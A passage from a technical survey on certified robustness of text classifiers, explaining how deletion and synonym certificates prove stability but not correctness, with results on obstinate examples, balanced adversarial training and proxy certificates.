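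Deletion smoothing accepts any base classifier, so it could in principle certify a detector of unwatermarked text. The experiments in *CERT-ED* and those on AdaptDel and LipsLev did not test such a detector, only classifiers for tasks such as topics, sentiment, spam and unreliable news. The method might also be a poor fit for generated text. Deleting 90% of the words destroys most of the evidence that detectors such as Binoculars use, because the remaining words lose their context. A detector trained on the remaining words might still work, but a radius of six words would cover little of what attackers do. The synonym swaps in Shill and Nandi's tests changed about a fifth of the words, or 60 words in a 300-word text.

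## What a certificate does and does not establish

All the certificates in the last three sections prove that a prediction stays the same under certain edits. Users of a classifier want to know whether the prediction is right, and that takes three premises. Let x be the original text, S(x) its perturbation set, f the classifier and O the oracle:

1. Stability: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).
2. Validity: O(x′) = O(x) for every x′ in S(x).
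3. Correctness: f(x) = O(x).

A certificate proves only stability, meaning that f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ the attacker can submit. For f to be right about all of those texts, it must also be right about the original, f(x) = O(x), and the attacker's changes must preserve the true label, O(x) = O(x′). *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) likewise describes robust accuracy as a measure of "stability rather than correctness". *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes the goal of being right on the original and constant around it from the goal of matching the true label throughout the region.

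A prediction can be certified even if it is wrong. Researchers check correctness against the labels of a test set. When Zargarbashi and colleagues ran the deletion certificate on AG News, 89.3% of the texts had a certified radius of at least one edit, but only 84.7% were both certified and correctly classified. For the 4.6% that were certified but misclassified, the classifier provably gives the same wrong answer to every text within one edit of the original.

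*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case, in which a classifier gives every input the same label and is therefore perfectly stable but useless. If half the reviews in a test set are positive, a program that labels every review positive has a certified accuracy of 50% at a radius of a thousand words.

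Validity is usually assumed, but in the running example, replacing "moving" with "boring" is enough to violate it. If f correctly classifies the "moving" version as positive and that prediction is certified against any one-word replacement, f provably classifies the "boring" version as positive too, and certified accuracy counts this as a success.

### The separation limit

Suppose two texts x and z are at most r edits apart and have different correct labels, O(x) ≠ O(z). If the classifier f has a certificate of radius r on x, then z is in the certified region, so f(z) = f(x). Since the correct labels differ, f is wrong about at least one of the two texts.

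This limits the useful radius for each text x. Suppose the nearest text with a different correct label is m edits away. A classifier that labels x correctly can be right throughout a certified region around x only if the radius is less than m. For the film review, m is 1 when an edit can replace any word, so the largest such radius is zero.

A certificate also limits accuracy when each review in a collection is paired with a version of opposite sentiment at most r edits away. If the classifier has a certificate of radius r on 60% of the originals, it gives both texts in each of those pairs the same label, so at least one label is wrong. Its accuracy over all the texts is therefore at most 70%.

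Negation produces many pairs of similar texts with opposite correct labels. Inserting "not" changes one word, and turning "would" into "wouldn't" adds three characters. "It is now worth watching" and "It is not worth watching" differ by one letter. A long review that repeats its verdict may keep its correct label after several such changes, so the limit matters most for short texts. RanMASK certified more than half of the film-review sentences in SST-2 against any change to two words (or perhaps one, given the apparent counting error). Changing one or two words is enough to reverse most single-sentence reviews, so most of those certificates presumably cover at least one text that the classifier gets wrong.

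For detectors of generated text, validity holds in one sense and fails in another. Every edited copy of a machine-written review keeps its provenance label, but a certificate covers strings, whoever wrote them. If a model writes "A moving film from start to finish" and a person independently writes "A touching film from start to finish", a detector with a radius of one word on either must give both the same label. (When a person and a model produce the same string, this happens even at radius zero.)

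Long documents with different labels rarely differ by only a few words by chance, but a labeling rule can create such pairs. Suppose an essay counts as AI-written once a model has supplied 30% of its words. A 300-word essay with 90 of the model's words is AI-written, but if the student replaces one of those words with their own, the essay counts as human-written. A detector certified against one replacement on either version gives both the same label, so it is wrong about one of them.

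### Changing the label inside a certified region

Chen and colleagues call an edited text x′ an obstinate example when the classifier labels the original text x correctly (f(x) = O(x)) and its prediction stays the same after the edit (f(x′) = f(x)), but the correct label changes (O(x′) ≠ O(x)). Image researchers call this an "invariance-based adversarial example".

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) adds two restrictions. The new label must be a real class, so an input that has become meaningless doesn't count. The change must also be small, because otherwise any input of another class that the classifier already gets wrong could serve as the edited version.

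Researchers looked for images whose correct label had changed inside regions where a classifier's output was provably constant. They used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the certificate covered changes of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each digit, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it within that limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted a digit's correct label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new one.

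The program changed the label people gave to 37% of its images, and the researcher did so for 88%. The classifier had a proven accuracy of at least 87% under changes of this size. On the program's images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but many of the changes were invalid because they altered the label people gave the image.

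Undefended networks made this kind of mistake less often. With a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the images whose label had changed, while a network adversarially trained at that limit agreed on none. The sample is small, since only about a fifth of 100 images changed label. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at different limits, accuracy on the relabelled images also fell as the training limit rose.

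Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding a measure of distance that solves this problem is as hard as the classification task itself. The measure would have to place every input with the same correct label closer to any given input than those with a different label. With such a measure, one could classify perfectly by keeping a single labelled example of each class and giving any new input the label of the nearest example.

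Ordinary test sets tend not to reveal when a classifier is constant over too large a region, because it can still score well if the data contain no close pairs with different labels. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so a digit halfway between a 3 and a 5 hardly ever occurs. Close pairs with different labels are probably rare in review collections too, since few people write two reviews of a film that differ by one word, one praising it and the other condemning it.

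Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to train a digit classifier against both kinds of error:

| Training | Ordinary digits | Adversarial, label unchanged | Handmade, label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

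A network trained on both kinds together did worse on each than the best network specialized for that kind. After an ordinarily trained network received further training on label-changing images, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9% when the program assigned the labels, but was 95.0% when a majority of ten people chose them.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in text. They used two tasks with pairs of sentences, because reversing the meaning of one word often breaks the relation between them. In MNLI, as in SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in QQP it decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates.

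In one experiment, BERT and RoBERTa were trained on randomly chosen synonyms, as in SAFER, and attacked in two ways. One attack could replace any number of words with synonyms, and succeeded if the prediction changed. The other replaced a single word with an antonym from WordNet, and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. For example, BERT correctly classified two questions about the difference between analogue and digital systems as duplicates. When "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them, BERT still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

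Chen and colleagues' remedy, balanced adversarial training, gives each training text x two companions, a synonym version x_s and an antonym version x_a. In the better of its two forms, it adds this term to the usual loss:

max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)).

Here d is the distance between the network's internal representations, and m is a margin. The term reaches zero once the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version by at least m. Training therefore pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. The results for BERT were as follows, with A2T as an example of standard adversarial training:

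| Task | Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| | A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| | Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| QQP | Ordinary | 90.8% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| | A2T | 90.7% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| | SAFER | 90.9% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| | Balanced | 90.8% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

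SAFER training made the antonym attack more successful on both tasks, and the same happened with RoBERTa. Balanced training made the antonym attack much less successful without lowering ordinary accuracy, but it lost much of SAFER's protection against synonyms.

The evidence for a general trade-off in text classifiers is weaker than the evidence from image classifiers. The antonym attack already succeeded 57.5% of the time on the ordinary MNLI classifier, so most of the obstinacy existed before any robust training. A2T improved both figures on both tasks for BERT. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of swapping antonyms, they found the trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

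Nobody checked the labels of the altered texts. Chen and colleagues assumed that replacing a word with its antonym changes the correct label, and they chose tasks and classes where it usually should, but some of the attacks counted as successes may be cases where the model's prediction was correct. Balanced training also used the same kind of WordNet antonyms as the test, so it may help less against other reversals of meaning.

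The separation limit doesn't explain these results by itself, because it applies to texts inside a certified region, and a good synonym list keeps antonyms out of that region. A classifier could in principle keep the same label for every listed synonym swap and still change it for every antonym swap. SAFER-trained models did worse on antonyms, which suggests that they had become less sensitive to individual words in general.

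### What a syntactic guarantee is still good for

Defenders of certificates can answer that researchers choose perturbation sets to preserve the label. Synonym lists exclude antonyms as far as possible, and small radii mostly cover typing errors and single swaps. Chen and colleagues themselves cite earlier human evaluations in which synonym attacks usually kept the label. The better attacks in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study usually kept it too.

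Validity requires every text in the set to keep the correct label, so it can fail even when most swaps are harmless. Suppose a review has 40 replaceable words with eight synonyms each, giving 320 possible single swaps. If each swap has an independent 1% chance of changing the correct label, the chance that all 320 preserve it is 0.99³²⁰, or about 4%. Validity would therefore fail for about 96% of such reviews, even though 99% of single swaps are harmless.

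A better defence of certificates is that they rule out a class of attacks even if some of the edits they cover change the correct label. Suppose a spam filter correctly flags a message and has a certificate covering changes of up to six words. A spammer cannot get the message through by changing six words or fewer. If some of those edits would make the message innocent, the filter will wrongly flag the result, but that does not help the spammer.

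The certificate is much less reassuring when the filter approves a message. Suppose a filter correctly passes a genuine invoice and has a certificate against one changed word. A fraudster copies the invoice and replaces the supplier's account number with another. If the number counts as one word, the filter provably passes the forgery too. A larger radius makes this worse, because it gives the fraudster more words to change. So it makes sense to report a filter's radii separately for flagged and approved texts, and to treat a large radius on approved texts as a possible weakness.

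Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. They count how many texts a certified region contains, but not how many of those texts have the same true label as the original.

### Measuring how much of a region keeps its label

One could estimate the share of texts in a certified region whose correct label has changed by sampling from the region and asking several readers to label each text. Mixing in unedited texts would measure how often readers ordinarily disagree, and readers would need to be able to say that a text has no clear label. If all 300 texts in a sample kept their label, the true share would be below 1% with 95% confidence.

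Even if uniform sampling showed that a classifier fails on at most 1% of the texts in a region, there could still be many failures. Replacing just one word in a 228-word email can produce about 11.5 million texts, and 1% of those is 115,000. Uniform sampling is also misleading because most random replacements are nonsense that leaves the label unchanged or makes it unclear. A sample of plausible replacements proposed by a language model would be more informative, but the result would apply only to those replacements, not to the whole region.

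Readers could also search for failures by trying to change a certified text's correct label within the certified number of edits. Others would then confirm the new label. Each confirmed change shows that validity fails for that text. The search should involve people because, in Tramèr and colleagues' results, a program changed 37% of the labels and a person changed 88% under the same limit. They point out that Kaushik and colleagues (2019) had already asked people to change the label of documents with as few edits as possible.

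Researchers could use this result to correct certified accuracy. If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 60% at radius 2, and people can reverse the correct label of 40% of the certified texts by changing at most two words, then at most 36% of the test texts are both certified and free of provable errors. The share could be lower because people may have missed some reversals.

### Certifying the text that arrives

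Experiments usually certify unedited test texts. A deployed system receives only the submitted text, which may already have been edited, so its certificate has to cover every original that could have been edited into that text. If the attacker made at most r edits and the classifier gives the same label to all those possible originals, the received text gets the same label as the actual original would have.

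Edit distance with insertions, deletions and substitutions is symmetric, so the texts within a given distance of the received text are also the ones an attacker could have changed into it with that many edits. Synonym lists based on nearest neighbours may not be symmetric. For example, "touching" may be among the eight nearest neighbours of "moving" when "moving" is not among the eight nearest neighbours of "touching". To find the possible original words, the defender must then look for every word whose list contains the received word.

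An attacker can also make a text lose its certificate without changing the prediction. After an attack of r edits, the prediction is guaranteed to stay stable for another r edits only if the original text was certified for 2r. On AG News, the deletion certificate covered 84.7% of texts with a correct prediction at radius 1 and 75.2% at radius 2. If a system must still certify texts after a one-word attack, its designers should expect coverage closer to 75.2%.

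When a text has no certificate at the required radius, the standard procedure is to abstain, for example by sending the text to a person. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' test, a system requiring a radius of 1 abstained on 10.7% of texts and was right on 94.8% of the rest. At radius 3, it would abstain on 38.2% and be right on 97.6% of the rest. Certified predictions are therefore right more often, but a certificate doesn't prove that a particular prediction is right.

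Abstaining doesn't catch obstinate examples, because stable predictions are accepted. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between a model's sensitivity and its uncertainty, not to a conflict between two types of robustness. On that view, the classifier should have become less confident when "difference" was changed to "sameness".

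Certificates from random sampling also hold only with a stated confidence for each text. If 95% of 4,000 variants get the same label, the lower limit on that label's probability is about 0.944 at 95% confidence. Dividing the permitted error by 1,000 gives 95% confidence in 1,000 certificates at once and lowers the limit only to about 0.935. At a deletion rate of 90%, the radius is five words with either limit. Repeated submissions are a bigger problem. If a system draws new variants each time and has a 5% chance of issuing a false certificate, someone who submits the same text 20 times has up to a 64% chance of getting at least one.

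### Comparing radii in different units

A radius of two characters covers a very different region from a radius of two words, and a total synonym rank of 46 is even harder to compare with either. Huang and colleagues compare certified regions by the number of texts they contain, on a logarithmic scale. For edit distance, they report a lower bound that is at most a factor of ten below the true number.

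The number of versions in a region doesn't show whether the edits are harmless. The film review's synonym region contains 4.8 million versions, nearly 14 times as many as the region that allows any one word to be replaced with any word from a vocabulary of 50,265. But only the smaller region contains "A boring film from start to finish", which changes the review's sentiment.

Two certificates are easy to compare only when one certified region contains the other. A certificate against two edits of any type is stronger than one against two replacements, because it covers all the same texts and more. Neither region for the film review contains the other, because one allows every word to change, while the other allows only one word to change but lets any word replace it. In such cases, the fairest comparison is to run both classifiers on the same attacked texts and report how many of the texts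 fall inside each region.

### Proxy certificates

The less compute-intensive substitute for the deletion certificate on AG News is an example of what Zargarbashi and colleagues call a proxy certificate. It enforces a chosen limit, such as 5%, on the average share of texts that the system approves despite a changed prediction.

The method first runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration texts. It then takes one random variant of each text and records the classifier's score for the predicted label. The proxy approves a text if this score is above a threshold, λ. An approval is false if the text failed the full certificate, so the method chooses the lowest λ that approves few enough of the calibration texts that failed.

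Because the attacker can influence the score, the calibration limit must be stricter than 5%. With random deletion at a rate q, the limit for r inserted words is 5% × q^r, or 4.5% for one insertion at a rate of 90%. With 199 calibration texts, the rule is

(1 + false approvals) / 200 ≤ 0.045,

so λ may let through at most eight of the texts that failed. For replaced words, the correction subtracts 1 − q^r instead. At the same rate, that would leave 5% − 10%, which is below zero, so no threshold works. This explains why the text experiments cover only insertions.

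Once λ is set, the approval decision takes one run of the classifier. In the main image experiment, the full certificate took 1,950 runs per image and choosing the label took another 50. The proxy replaced the 1,950 runs with one but still needed the other 50, so the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51, a factor of about 39.

On AG News, the proxy approved 70.7% of texts at radius 1, compared with 89.3% for the full certificate. False approvals made up 4.5% of all texts, or about 6% of those approved. At radius 3, the proxy approved 23.9%, and up to 15% of those approvals could be false.

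A system can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects a text. This approves more texts but saves less time. With the image experiment's budget of 2,000 runs, the rejection rates on AG News would make the combined system about 3.2 times as fast as the full certificate at radius 1, and 1.3 times as fast at radius 3.

The average can also hide large differences between groups. In a test on small photographs, about 12% of the approvals for cats and deer were false at one radius, compared with 4% for ships. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using proxies where a known rate of mistakes is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. A proxy would be a poor basis for accusing a particular student, because its guarantee doesn't apply to any one essay.
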